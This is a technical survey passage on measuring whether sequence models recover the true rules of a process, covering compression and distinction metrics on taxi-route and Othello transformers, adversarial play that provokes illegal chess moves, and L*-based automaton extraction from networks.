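- Suppose each walker picks a position at random, walks straight there and then stays for good. After RS the walker is at 2, and after RRS at 3. The rules separate these positions, but in the data nothing except S ever follows either prefix. They share a causal state, and a perfect predictor has no reason to tell them apart.
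- Suppose instead that walkers tend to keep going in the same direction. R and RRL both lead to position 2, but another R is more likely after R than after RRL. The position is the same and the causal states differ, so a perfect predictor must remember more than the rules require.

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, apply the idea of causal states to networks trained on a simulator's output. The simulator's state contains everything needed to predict that output, so the causal states are never finer than the simulator's states. Their limiting case is Othello without flipping, in which a disc's square alone determines its colour. They argue that making a network larger does not push it to represent distinctions that the causal states discard.

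They also tested a way to make the causal states finer. In their simulated world, two discs move across a plane and the network receives one-dimensional pictures from a fixed viewpoint. In a modified version, the viewpoint changes, and the network must form its internal state before it receives the next viewpoint. Two histories then share a causal state only if they predict the same pictures from every viewpoint. The researchers edited the discs' positions in the network's activations and scored the predicted picture from −1 (matching the unedited world) to +1 (matching the edited one). With one editing method and a coarse picture of eight pixels, training with changing viewpoints raised the score from 0.21 to 0.55.

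The gain disappeared when the network could reread the whole history after learning the viewpoint. This matters for transformers because they can access the entire prefix at every step. The outputs of a network that predicts optimally must depend on the causal state, but the network need not store that state in any one place.

Predicting only a limited distance ahead requires even less. On the line of 1,000 positions with evenly chosen legal moves, a model that predicts at most 100 tokens ahead can treat positions 500 and 501 as the same without losing accuracy.

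### Measuring the distance from a known source

If researchers generate the data from a source whose probabilities they know, they can measure how far a model is from optimal prediction. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the source P and the model M is a difference between two losses:

KL(P‖M) = H(P, M) − H(P).

H(P, M) is the model's average loss on strings from the source, and H(P) is the source's entropy, the lowest average loss any model could achieve. Nobody knows H(P) for ordinary text, so a given loss might be close to that minimum or far above it. *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* calculated the entropy of its random automata exactly and estimated the model's loss from samples.

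Those automata allow every symbol in every state, so no string is illegal. Even an untrained softmax network would therefore recover the rules in the strict sense, and only the frequencies can show whether a network tracks the states. The networks did not match those frequencies closely. For an automaton and a network of average characteristics, the fitted divergence was 8.7 bits per string for recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time, and 13.5 bits for transformers. The researchers did not tune the training to each language, which probably hurt the transformers more.

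The strongest predictor of divergence for recurrent networks was the rank of the automaton. Each state has a list of scores for the next symbol, and the rank is the size of the largest set of these lists in which none is a combination of the others. The paper proves that a network needs an internal vector with at least that many dimensions to match the automaton exactly. For transformers, the average length of the strings mattered most. Automata with higher entropy were easier for both kinds of network, perhaps because a nearly random source has little structure to learn.

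Finite automata cannot describe unlimited nesting, such as clauses within clauses. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) brings the method closer to natural language by using a corpus generated from a probabilistic grammar. The grammar's rules expand phrases into smaller parts with known probabilities.

However, the divergence is still a weak measure of illegal moves, especially in rare states. If a state comes up once in 10,000 tokens, a model that gives half of its probability there to illegal tokens adds only about 0.00007 per token to the divergence, using natural logarithms. Even zero divergence implies that the model has recovered the rules only if every legal move has a positive probability in the source. For the walker who always heads for position 5, zero divergence implies that the model has not recovered the rules, because a model that matches those walks exactly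 never allows L.

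## Comparing the model's continuations with the true ones

When researchers know the rules of a process, they can work out the legal continuations of any prefix and compare them with the continuations a model produces. The simplest comparison covers only the next token.

### One token ahead

In the next-token test, the tester gives the model a prefix from a held-out game or ride and checks whether the model's top prediction for the next token is legal. The score is the share of prefixes for which that prediction is legal.

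Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues applied a version of this test to chess in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021). They trained a small transformer on 200,000 human games in a notation that names the two squares of each move, so f1 followed by b5 means that the piece on f1 moves to b5. Because each square is one token, they could test predictions for a single piece by giving the model the game so far, followed by the starting square of the piece that moved next. The model's next token was its prediction of where that piece would land. To predict a legal square, the model has to distinguish, for example, a bishop from a knight on f1 and track which pieces block its path. In 1,000 positions from 51 to 100 moves into a game, the top prediction was a legal landing square 97.7% of the time.

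Toshniwal and colleagues also checked the rest of the legal squares. If a piece has R legal landing squares, its R-precision is the share of the model's top R predictions that are legal. This score needs no probability threshold, because the rules determine R. The model scored only 85.6%, and 83.8% when asked about a piece that could have moved but did not. They expected a gap, because players make only moves that serve some purpose, so the training games contain few of the other legal moves.

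Li and colleagues ran the next-token test on Othello, in which each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs. A network trained on 20 million random legal games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time. The rate was 5.17% for a network trained on human tournament games and 93.29% for an untrained one. To check that the first network had not simply memorised games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained another network on the rest. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

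In principle, a test needs to look only one token ahead. Vafa and colleagues proved that a model recovers a DFA if and only if, after every legal prefix, it gives positive probability to every legal next token and no others.

The next-token test is much weaker than this condition. It checks one token per prefix instead of every token, covers only the prefixes in the test set, and averages the results, so a model can make some errors and still score close to 100%.

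In cumulative Connect-4, the model that ignores the board can still get a near-perfect average score. It can make an illegal move only when a column is full. On a board with n rows, each column holds between 0 and n discs, so the share of boards with no full column is (n/(n + 1))⁷. This share is 34% for the usual six rows and 99.3% for 1,000 rows, so the model's score approaches 100% as the board grows.

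The one-token test fails here because most boards allow the same moves for a long time. With 1,000 rows, about 8 × 10¹⁸ boards have every column at most half full. Any two of them have the same legal continuations for the next 500 moves, so telling them apart requires comparing continuations at least 501 moves long.

### The boundary between two states

Vafa and colleagues' solution is to ignore the continuations that two states have in common and look at the points where they first differ. For two states q₁ and q₂, they define the Myhill-Nerode interior as the set of sequences that are legal from both:

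interior(q₁, q₂) = Legal(q₁) ∩ Legal(q₂).

The Myhill-Nerode boundary contains the shortest sequences that separate the states:

boundary(q₁, q₂) = { x ∈ Legal(q₁) \ Legal(q₂) : every shorter beginning of x is in the interior }.

The order of the states matters. On the five-position walk, the shortest sequence in boundary(3, 2) is LL, which is legal from 3 but runs off the left end from 2. The shortest in boundary(2, 3) is RRR, which is legal from 2 but runs off the right end from 3.

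A model has boundaries too. Take a prefix s₁ that leads to q₁ and a prefix s₂ that leads to q₂, and replace Legal(q₁) and Legal(q₂) in the definitions with Gen(s₁) and Gen(s₂), the sets of sequences that the model can generate after each prefix. If B is the true boundary and Bₘ is the model's, two scores compare them:

recall = |B ∩ (Gen(s₁) \ Gen(s₂))| / |B|

precision = |Bₘ ∩ (Legal(q₁) \ Legal(q₂))| / |Bₘ|.

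Recall is the share of the true differences that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are true. The model that ignores the Connect-4 board has a recall of 0 for every pair of different boards, because it generates the same sequences after every prefix.

The five-position walk is small enough to calculate both scores by hand. Suppose a network admits exactly the legal moves after every prefix, with two exceptions. It leaves out S immediately after the one-move walk R, and after any S it admits L, even at position 1. Take s₁ = RR, which leads to position 3, and s₂ = R, which leads to position 2, and consider suffixes of up to three moves. Four of them matter:

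| Suffix | Legal from 3 | Legal from 2 | Admitted after RR | Admitted after R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | yes | yes | yes | no |
| LL | yes | no | yes | no |
| LSL | yes | no | yes | yes |
| SLL | yes | no | yes | no |

The true boundary is LL, LSL and SLL. The network separates the two prefixes on LL and SLL but not on LSL, because it wrongly allows the last L after R, so its recall is 2/3. The network's own boundary is S and LL. SLL is not in it because the first move, S, already separates the prefixes. LL really does distinguish the positions, but S is legal from both, so precision is 1/2. This network could still score 100% on the next-token test if its most probable move is always legal.

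### Compression and distinction

The distinction metric averages these two scores over pairs of different states drawn at random. The compression metric applies precision to two different prefixes that lead to the same state. The true boundary is empty for such a pair, so any difference between the model's continuations of the two prefixes is an error. The pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise.

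In the example, R and RRL both lead to position 2, but the network admits S only after RRL, so the pair should fail. The result depends on the order of the prefixes, because in practice Vafa and colleagues sample continuations after one prefix and check them after the other. If they sample after RRL, some continuations begin with S and the pair fails, but if they sample after R, none do and the pair passes.

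Sampling is necessary because a complete boundary can contain exponentially many sequences, or infinitely many if the process has loops. For the taxi models, the researchers checked 30 sampled continuations per pair in the compression test. The compression score is an upper bound because more samples can only reveal more failures. For one taxi model, it fell from 0.14 with 10 samples to 0.10 with 30. In the distinction test, the researchers listed the true boundary only up to five moves and estimated the model's boundary from another 30 samples.

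*Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) describes a related measure for models that can write out a chess position. The tester gives the model a list of moves, asks for the resulting position, and compares the legal move sequences from that position with those from the true one. This gives partial credit for a nearly correct position, but unlike the boundary scores, it also counts all the sequences that are legal from both positions.

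### The Manhattan taxi models

Vafa and colleagues built their main test from records of 15 million New York taxi rides in early 2014. They kept about 3.4 million distinct rides within Manhattan and matched each pickup and drop-off to the nearest of 4,580 intersections. The records did not include routes, so the researchers generated them in three ways:

- Shortest routes follow the shortest path by distance. This gave 2.9 million training rides and 120 million tokens.
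- Shortest routes under simulated traffic add a random delay to every street before finding the best path. With 50 different sets of delays, this gave 31 million rides and 1.7 billion tokens.
- Random walks start at a random intersection and take random legal turns for up to 100 tokens. This gave 91 million rides and 4.7 billion tokens.

The sequences represent each street segment as one of eight compass directions. No origin-destination pair appears in both the training and test data. On each dataset the researchers trained two transformers, with 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and analysed the one that better predicted held-out rides. This was the smaller model for shortest routes and the larger one for the other two datasets.

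The models were good at planning routes. On trips they had not seen, 97% of the routes from the shortest-routes model were the true shortest path. The researchers then compared two older tests with their new ones. The older tests were the next-token test and a linear probe that predicted the current intersection from the network's last layer:

| Training routes | Next-token test | Probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
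|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The scores of 1.00 on the next-token test are rounded, and none of the models was perfect. (Compression for the random-walk model was 0.46 in the smaller run that compared thresholds.)

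The random-walk model's compression failures appeared only over longer continuations. The model scored 100% when the researchers compared single next tokens after two routes to the same state, but 50% when they compared complete continuations.

Compression is a severe test because a single disagreement fails a pair. If each of the 30 continuations is about 80 moves long, a pair involves about 2,400 checks. If disagreements occurred at random, a rate of one in 3,500 tokens would fail half of the pairs. This strictness matches the definition of recovery, but a score of 0.50 does not mean that the model's predictions differ half of the time.

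The low distinction scores of the two shortest-route models are harder to interpret. Their training data contain few legal detours, so even a perfect predictor of those data would have low distinction recall. Its precision could also be low. Suppose the best turn is east at one intersection and north at another. The predictor would generate "east" only at the first, although east may be legal at both, and the metric would count that as a false difference. Compression does not have this problem, because the best route from a given intersection to a given destination does not depend on how the taxi got there. But the compression test uses random routes as prefixes, which are unlike anything in the shortest-route models' training data.

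### The reconstructed maps

To visualise the errors, Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that each model's rides implied. They sampled 6,400 rides between random intersections and traced each one on a map that had the real intersections but initially no streets. When a turn matched a real street, the algorithm added that street, so rides with only legal turns produce a map with only real streets. When a turn matched no real street, the algorithm invented one in the stated direction, choosing the endpoint that let the most later turns work. Invented streets could be at most half a mile long, and each intersection could have at most four streets leaving it, though the researchers also tried looser limits.

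The map from the random-walk model contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers to cross the streets below. The algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 rides onto the map. The maps were also incoherent when the researchers used 50,000 rides on trips like those in the training data, even though more than 95% of those rides were legal.

A model with a perfect map might produce a similar map to this one if it occasionally output the wrong direction. To test this, the researchers changed the direction of a turn in 20% of a set of legal rides, the same share as the model's rides that contained an error. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors of this kind do not explain the model's map.

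However, the control does not rule out a model that has the right map but tracks the taxi's position incorrectly. In a control ride, the turns after the error are still correct for the taxi's real position, so the algorithm can often repair the ride with one short false street. If a model has the position wrong, its later turns may fit a different intersection, and the algorithm has to add a longer false street to reach a place where they work. A map drawn from output cannot distinguish a wrong map from a wrong position on a correct map, which is Beckmann and colleagues' main objection to the original conclusion.

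### Detours

Besides forcing the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, Vafa and colleagues tried a milder kind of detour. With a fixed probability at each step, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one, as long as the destination remained within reach. The shares of valid rides were:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
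| Shortest, with traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The shortest-routes model seems to have had almost no ability to recover from detours. Its training rides average about 38 turns, so at a detour rate of 1%, about 68% of rides of that length have no detour. Almost exactly the same share of rides were valid, which suggests that nearly every ride with even one detour failed. However, the model's training data contained no rides that left the shortest route. The result is strong evidence that the model does not plan from a general street map, but it leaves open what the model learned about ordinary rides.

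Vafa and colleagues point out that the model with the best compression and distinction scores also coped best with detours. With only three models, which differ in their training data, this is weak support for the metrics. Later experiments on the same random walks complicate the picture. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained narrower networks for six passes through the data instead of one. They compared ordinary next-token training with three methods that add a further objective:

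| Training method | Next-token test | Compression | Valid rides with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 100% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several future tokens, predicted separately | 100% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Several future tokens, predicted jointly | 100% | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next token and next internal state | 100% | 0.71 | 95% |

The joint method halved the compression score compared with ordinary training, but its model handled detours slightly better. A low compression score therefore does not always indicate fragile navigation.

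The last method, NextLat, trains the network to predict its own next internal state from the current state and the next token. This is meant to make the network summarise the past in a form it can update step by step. The map reconstructed from the network had fewer false streets. But the improvement in compression may be small. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original benchmark code on these networks, they measured compression scores of 0.52 for next-token training and 0.56 for NextLat.

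Training a network to merge histories that share a future can also introduce errors. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, showed this in a linear model with two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Because D leads to E just as C does, training the model to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the step from A to D, which is on neither route. They proposed extra objectives that tie the network's predicted internal states to those it later computes, and report that these improved legality, compression and robustness to disturbances on the taxi data.

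### Tournament and random Othello

Vafa and colleagues also applied their metrics to the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained:

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Random legal | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The network trained on random games scored close to perfect on every measure. This shows that a transformer trained only to predict the next token can pass the compression test, so the taxi models' failures can't be explained by the test being impossible for trained networks.

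In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa attributes the difference to the range of moves in the data, since random games include "even the bad moves championship players wouldn't make".

The compression score of 0.00 for the tournament network probably understates how much of the rules it recovered. To find two move orders that led to the same board, the researchers simulated 1,000 random games and picked boards that came up in at least two of them. The tournament network was therefore tested on random play, which it had not seen in training. Training on tournament games would also lead it to give weak legal moves very low probabilities, some of which may be close enough to the 0.01 threshold to fail a pair.

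The next-token test already showed a large difference between the two Othello networks, although Vafa and colleagues say that the older tests made them look similar. Their accuracies were close, at about 95% and 99.99%, but their error rates were 5.17% and 0.01%. Over 60-move games, the first rate means about three illegal choices per game and the second about one every 170 games. The test was much less informative for the taxi models, which all scored close to 100%.

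### Missing state or uneven probabilities

A failed compression test shows that, under the chosen threshold, a model does not allow the same continuations after two routes to the same state. This may be because the model did not represent the state at all. It may also have represented the state but given some turns slightly different probabilities after the two routes, one above the threshold and the other below. Or it may have represented the taxi's location correctly at the end of both routes but incorrectly during the continuations.

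Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes in the large random-walk model, which failed the compression test on 94 of them. In every pair, including those 94, they could read the correct shared intersection from the model's activations at the end of both routes, so the state was not missing when the continuations began.

They then took 60 pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination. The median length of the continuations, the compression score and the rate of illegal moves all changed with the distance to the destination:

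| Moves to destination | Continuation length | Compression | Illegal moves per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| 5–11 | 43 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| 21–30 | 72 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 0.40 | 4.45 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 0.17 | 9.18 |

The second row is evidence against near misses as a general explanation. With 30 continuations of about 43 moves, each pair involved roughly 1,300 checks, and all 60 pairs passed. If the model's probabilities often lay close to the threshold, some of those pairs should have failed. The continuations in the last three rows are almost equally long, but their scores range from 0.70 to 0.17, so length alone doesn't explain the differences either.

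Beckmann and colleagues conclude that compression failures occur mostly because the model loses its position in unfamiliar conditions, since the failures rise with the rate of illegal moves. When they added the signal for the correct intersection to the activations after every move, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their explanation, but about two thirds of the failures remained. The edit may have been too crude to correct every loss of position, or near misses may become more common when the destination is far away, and the experiment does not separate these possibilities.

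The distances also help explain the overall score of about 0.50. Vafa and colleagues drew intersections and destinations uniformly, so most pairs were far apart. Of the 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues examined, 128 had a destination more than 20 moves away, while a typical training ride starts 9 moves from its destination. At distances common in training, the model passes nearly every time. It still fails by the definition of recovery, which requires the right continuations from every state, but its score depends heavily on which states the tester chooses.

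Missing state is a more plausible explanation for the two models trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the shortest-routes model and 17% in the model with simulated traffic, using the method that worked for 99.6% in the random-walk model. But the original probe was right more than 90% of the time on both models, so whether state appears to be missing depends partly on how researchers read the activations.

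A high compression score can also mislead, because a model can give two prefixes the same wrong continuations. The always-S model from the five-position walk has perfect compression. Beckmann and colleagues found a milder case in a taxi model, which early in training had a compression score of 0.40 although fewer than 2% of its rides between distant intersections stayed on real streets. Compression is therefore informative only alongside distinction or a direct check of legality.

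All of these comparisons require a tester who knows the rules. Vafa and colleagues call this their main limitation, since their metrics assume a known process with finitely many states. They expect the ideas to extend to richer or partly unknown processes but leave most of that to future work. The one extension they include is a version for large language models, which uses direct questions about seating puzzles instead of token probabilities.

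## Searching for errors and extracting an automaton

Compression, distinction and next-token scores average over prefixes the tester draws in advance, so they can miss errors that occur only after unusual prefixes. A tester can instead choose each query based on the model's earlier answers. Balogh and Jelasity do this to find legal sequences after which a chess model breaks a rule. Other researchers use queries to reconstruct an automaton for the language a model generates, without needing to know the rules in advance.

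### Provoking an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity test a chess model by playing against it. The tester plays White and makes only legal moves, while the model plays Black and always outputs its most probable move. If W(s) is the set of legal moves after the sequence s, White plays

a* = argmax f(M, sa), over all a ∈ W(s),

where M is the model and f is a score for the sequence that results from adding the move a. White succeeds if the model ever replies with an illegal move or outputs the end-of-game token too early. The five strategies differ only in the score:

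- Illegal-move search scores a move by the highest probability that the model then gives to any illegal reply.
- The probe attack uses the error of a linear probe trained to read the board.
- The least-probable strategy plays the legal move that the model ranks lowest, as in the taxi detours of Vafa and colleagues.
- A random player serves as one baseline.
- As a second baseline, White plays the legal move that the model ranks highest.

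For example, the flawed network from the five-position walk gives the illegal move L a probability of 0.02 at position 1. Illegal-move search would play L from position 2 to reach position 1, but it would still fail because the network is sound under greedy decoding.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers with 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contained random legal chess games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The other three contained, respectively, 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games between the engine Stockfish and other engines, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. No training game was longer than 150 moves, counting each player's moves separately.

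One of the four training objectives was ordinary next-token prediction. Another trained the model to spread its probability evenly over all the legal next tokens, which gives it information about the rules that isn't in game records. The other two each combined one of these objectives with a board probe trained together with the model.

On games they had not seen, the models trained on the three largest datasets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. The researchers then took 1,000 ten-move openings from each model's training games and let every strategy play on from each opening. None of the 24 models was sound. White's success rates against four of the models trained on next-token prediction alone were:

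| Training games | Random | Model's top legal move | Least probable | Probe attack | Illegal-move search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95% | 42% | 95% | 89% | 99.6% |
| 2 million random | 85% | 41% | 84% | 78% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 67% | 17% | 52% | 54% | 97% |
| 16 million human | 11% | 29% | 7% | 6% | about 39% |

The model trained on 10 million random games chose legal moves 99.86% of the time in ordinary test games. At that rate, about one in eight games of average length would contain an illegal move if errors were independent. Illegal-move search produced an illegal move in nearly every game, so the model's errors are easy to reach by legal play, though rare in the test data.

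The success rates are lower bounds on how often a better opponent could succeed, because the search looks only one move ahead. A variant that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies succeeded in 48% of games against the human-game model. When that model played both sides, a violation occurred in 43% of games. This is higher than the original search's success rate, but it counts errors by either side. Illegal-move search is also slow, taking 29 seconds per game for one model, compared with 1.5 seconds for the least-probable strategy.

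### Why the human-game model looked safer

The human-game model seems far sounder than the others, but Balogh and Jelasity found that this depended on familiar openings. When they replaced the openings with random legal moves that did not appear in the training data, the success rate of illegal-move search rose from about 39% to 67% after 20 such moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. They suggest that the model tends to steer games back towards positions like those in its training data, because it predicts good moves as well as legal ones.

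Game length probably matters too. Against a random player, the model trained on human games played only about 50 moves per game after the opening. A model that imitates competent play can checkmate a random opponent quickly, which leaves it few chances to make an error.

The model trained on the same human games to spread its probability evenly has no such tendency to win. Its games against a random player lasted about 132 moves, and White succeeded in 91% of them. Much of this difference comes from games that went past 150 moves, the maximum length in training. Many of the models suddenly became very unreliable after that point.

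Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models lack a representation of the board that is independent of the length of the game. But the result could also come from the models' GPT-2 architecture, which learns a separate vector for each position in a sequence. Training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond the longest training game, so they could disrupt the output even of a model that tracks the board well.

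The researchers also trained 24 models with the LLaMA architecture, which encodes token positions differently. Some kept making legal moves past move 150, especially when trained on all the legal next tokens. But they were less sound overall, and most of their errors came before move 150. Illegal-move search succeeded in 66% of games against the next-token model trained on human games. Sequence length therefore explains some of the failures but not the general lack of soundness.

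White also wins when the model ends the game too early. About 70% of the human games in the Lichess data end before the rules require it, usually because a player resigns. When White played the model's own top legal moves, it won 21% of games through early endings and only 3% through illegal moves. A model that predicts a resignation may be predicting its data correctly, although it fails the test of soundness. Resignations cannot explain early endings by models trained on random games, because those games all continue until the rules end them. Yet when White used illegal-move search against the model trained on 10 million random games, the model ended the game too early in 50% of games and played an illegal move in 45%.

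### A correct board and an illegal move

If a model chose its moves using the board that a probe can read, White should be able to cause illegal moves by making that board less accurate. The probe attack made the probe much less accurate, but it was a poor way to cause illegal moves. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded less often than random play did.

Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether the probe's board was wrong when the model made an illegal move during the probe attack. For models trained on the three largest datasets, only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves were legal on the probe's board, so most were illegal on that board too. The share that was legal on the probe's board was higher, at 26% to 58%, for models trained on the two datasets of 500,000 games.

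They then compared two gradients at the model's last layer. One gives the direction in which changing the activations would alter the probe's error fastest, and the other does the same for the next-token prediction error. The average cosine distance between them was 0.966 to 1.000, where 1 means perpendicular. Two random directions in this layer's 768-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular, so the two tasks were hardly more related than expected by chance.

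Joint training made little difference to the legality of moves. For the human-game model, it raised the probe's accuracy on pieces from 92% to 99.99%, but the share of legal moves in test games stayed at about 99.8%. The success rate of the search for illegal moves fell only from about 39% to 35%.

These results are good evidence that the board information at the last layer has little influence on the move, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't use a board representation at all. The last layer feeds directly into the output, so the model could have used a board representation in earlier layers to work out its move.

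A model can also track the board correctly but misapply the rules. The most common errors included attempts to move a piece that could not move, for example because another piece blocked it or the player had to respond to a check. Only two types of error, moving from an empty square and moving the opponent's piece, clearly indicate that the model is tracking the board incorrectly.

### Learning an automaton from queries

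Finding an illegal move requires a tester who can recognise one. A different approach is to work out the rules that the model itself follows, and compare them with the true rules afterwards. The standard method is the algorithm L*, which Angluin (1987) introduced in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*. It learns a DFA by asking a "teacher" two kinds of question:

- A membership query asks whether a given string is in the language.
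- An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it is not, the teacher returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

In the version described in the University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, the learner keeps a list of access words, which each lead to a different state, and a list of test words, which are suffixes that tell those states apart. The learner can append each test word to any given word and ask whether the result is in the language. The sequence of answers is that word's row. This procedure is the Myhill-Nerode test, restricted to the listed suffixes.

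The learner can propose an automaton when no two access words have the same row and adding any one token to an access word gives a word with the same row as some access word. The access words become the states, and the token a leads from access word q to the access word with the same row as qa.

On the five-position walk, both lists start with only the empty word. The walk L is illegal and the empty walk is legal, so their rows differ and the learner adds L as an access word for the reject state. Its first automaton has one legal state, in which R and S are always legal and L never is. If the teacher always returns the shortest counterexample, the run continues as follows:

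| Round | Access words added | Test word added | Positions treated as one | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty, L | empty | 1 to 5 | RL |
| 2 | R | L | 2 to 5 | RRLL |
| 3 | RR | LL | 3 to 5 | RRRRR |
| 4 | RRR | RR | 4 and 5 | RRRRR |
| 5 | RRRR | R | none | none |

The third round shows how the learner uses a counterexample. Its automaton accepts RRRRR, but a fifth R runs off the end of the line. The learner replaces longer and longer beginnings of the counterexample with the access words that its automaton assigns to them, and asks about each result:

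1. The empty word followed by RRRRR is illegal.
2. R followed by RRRR is illegal.
3. RR followed by RRR is illegal.
4. RR followed by RR is legal.

The answer changes at the third R, where the automaton treats RRR like RR. The suffix RR distinguishes them because it is legal after RR but not after RRR. The learner therefore adds RRR to the access words and RR to the test words.

Access words always have different rows, so there are never more of them than states in the smallest correct automaton. Each counterexample adds at least one access word, so the learner needs at most six equivalence queries for the six states of the walk, and it used five. The final table has 120 entries, with five test words for each of the six access words and their 18 one-token extensions.

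### When no teacher can confirm the answer

A tester can answer membership queries by running the trained network on any given string. The tester can only approximate an equivalence query, because it is impossible to compare the network with an automaton on every possible string. Testing random strings is often a poor approximation. In the fourth round above, for example, RRRRR is the only one of the 243 five-letter strings that exposes the error.

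Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, proved the properties of a working L* program in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. If the language is regular and every counterexample is genuine, the program always stops, and its automaton is never larger than the smallest correct one. The automaton is guaranteed to be correct only if the teacher also never accepts a wrong one. An approximate teacher can therefore cause the learner to miss states, such as position 5, but not to add unnecessary ones.

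Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied L* to recurrent networks trained to classify whether strings belong to a language. To approximate equivalence queries, they grouped similar internal state vectors of the network to form a second automaton and compared it with the one from L*. When the two automata disagreed on a string, they ran the network on it to see which was wrong. If the L* automaton was wrong, the string became a counterexample. If the second automaton was wrong, the grouping was too coarse, so they split a group.

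The method recovered the correct automaton for all seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages, in under two seconds each. It also found errors in networks that had seemed perfect. One network, trained to recognize email addresses, had classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found that this network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

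But the method could not extract a useful automaton for the email network. After about three minutes, L* had proposed one with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues report that, for networks that had not learned their target language, extraction typically found several errors soon after starting, produced a large automaton and ran out of time.

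### Adding labels for the next symbol

Language models generate strings instead of classifying them, and nearly all of their samples may be legal. Legal strings alone can't show that an automaton accepts strings it should reject, which was also the obstacle in Gold's theorem. Bhattamishra and colleagues get around this by using the model's next-token probabilities as well as its strings.

For every prefix of a generated string, they record whether the string could stop there and which symbols could come next. The label for symbol σ after prefix x is

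φ(x, σ) = 1 if xσs is in the language for some suffix s, and 0 otherwise.

The walk RL has three prefixes, counting the empty one, and each has four labels: one for stopping and one each for L, R and S. For a language model, the truncation rule supplies the labels.

The labels contain information about illegal strings even though every example is legal. After RRRR, the label for R is 0 on the five-position line and 1 on a six-position line, so this one walk distinguishes the two lines. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove more generally that if two minimal automata differ and the target language is not empty, some string in the target language has different labels under the two.

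The hard case in the proof is a string z that the wrong automaton accepts but after which the target can never reach an accepting state. The proof takes the longest prefix of z from which the target can still reach an accepting state and completes it to a legal string. At the end of that prefix, the target labels the next symbol of z 0, while the wrong automaton labels it 1. So for any limit on the number of states, a finite set of labelled legal strings identifies the target.

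Finding the target can still take an impractical amount of computation. Suppose an automaton A accepts some strings of N bits. A second automaton, for strings of N + 1 bits, accepts u1 for every N-bit string u, but accepts u0 only when A accepts u. The labels before the last bit don't depend on A, so the only useful label is whether 0 can follow u, which is the same as whether A accepts u. Learning the second automaton with these extra labels is therefore no easier than learning A from strings marked "accepted" or "rejected". Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1994 that an efficient general method for learning automata from strings marked this way would break cryptographic systems such as RSA. This worst-case result does not imply that any particular language is hard to learn.

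A learner that chooses its own membership queries still faces the problem, even if every answer includes all the labels. For example, an automaton with 41 states can recognize the bit strings that end in a secret 40-bit code. Appending the code makes any string legal, so every next-symbol label is 1 whatever the code is. A query of k symbols rules out at most about k of the more than a trillion possible codes.

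### Asking the model to finish a string

Language models can provide a further kind of help, because a tester can give them a prefix and let them complete it. Bhattamishra and colleagues call this a generative query and use it to extend L*. Their algorithm samples a set of labelled strings from the model and looks for a label that the current automaton gets wrong. It then turns that label into an ordinary counterexample in one of three ways:

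- If the automaton is wrong about whether the string can stop at a prefix, the prefix itself is the counterexample.
- If the automaton allows a symbol that the model does not, the algorithm finds a string with that symbol that the automaton accepts. The model rejects it.
- If the model allows a symbol that the automaton does not, the algorithm asks the model to complete the string after that symbol. The automaton rejects the result.

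The second round of the walk could begin when the model labels L as 1 after R, although the first automaton never allows L. The model then completes RL into a legal walk that the automaton rejects.

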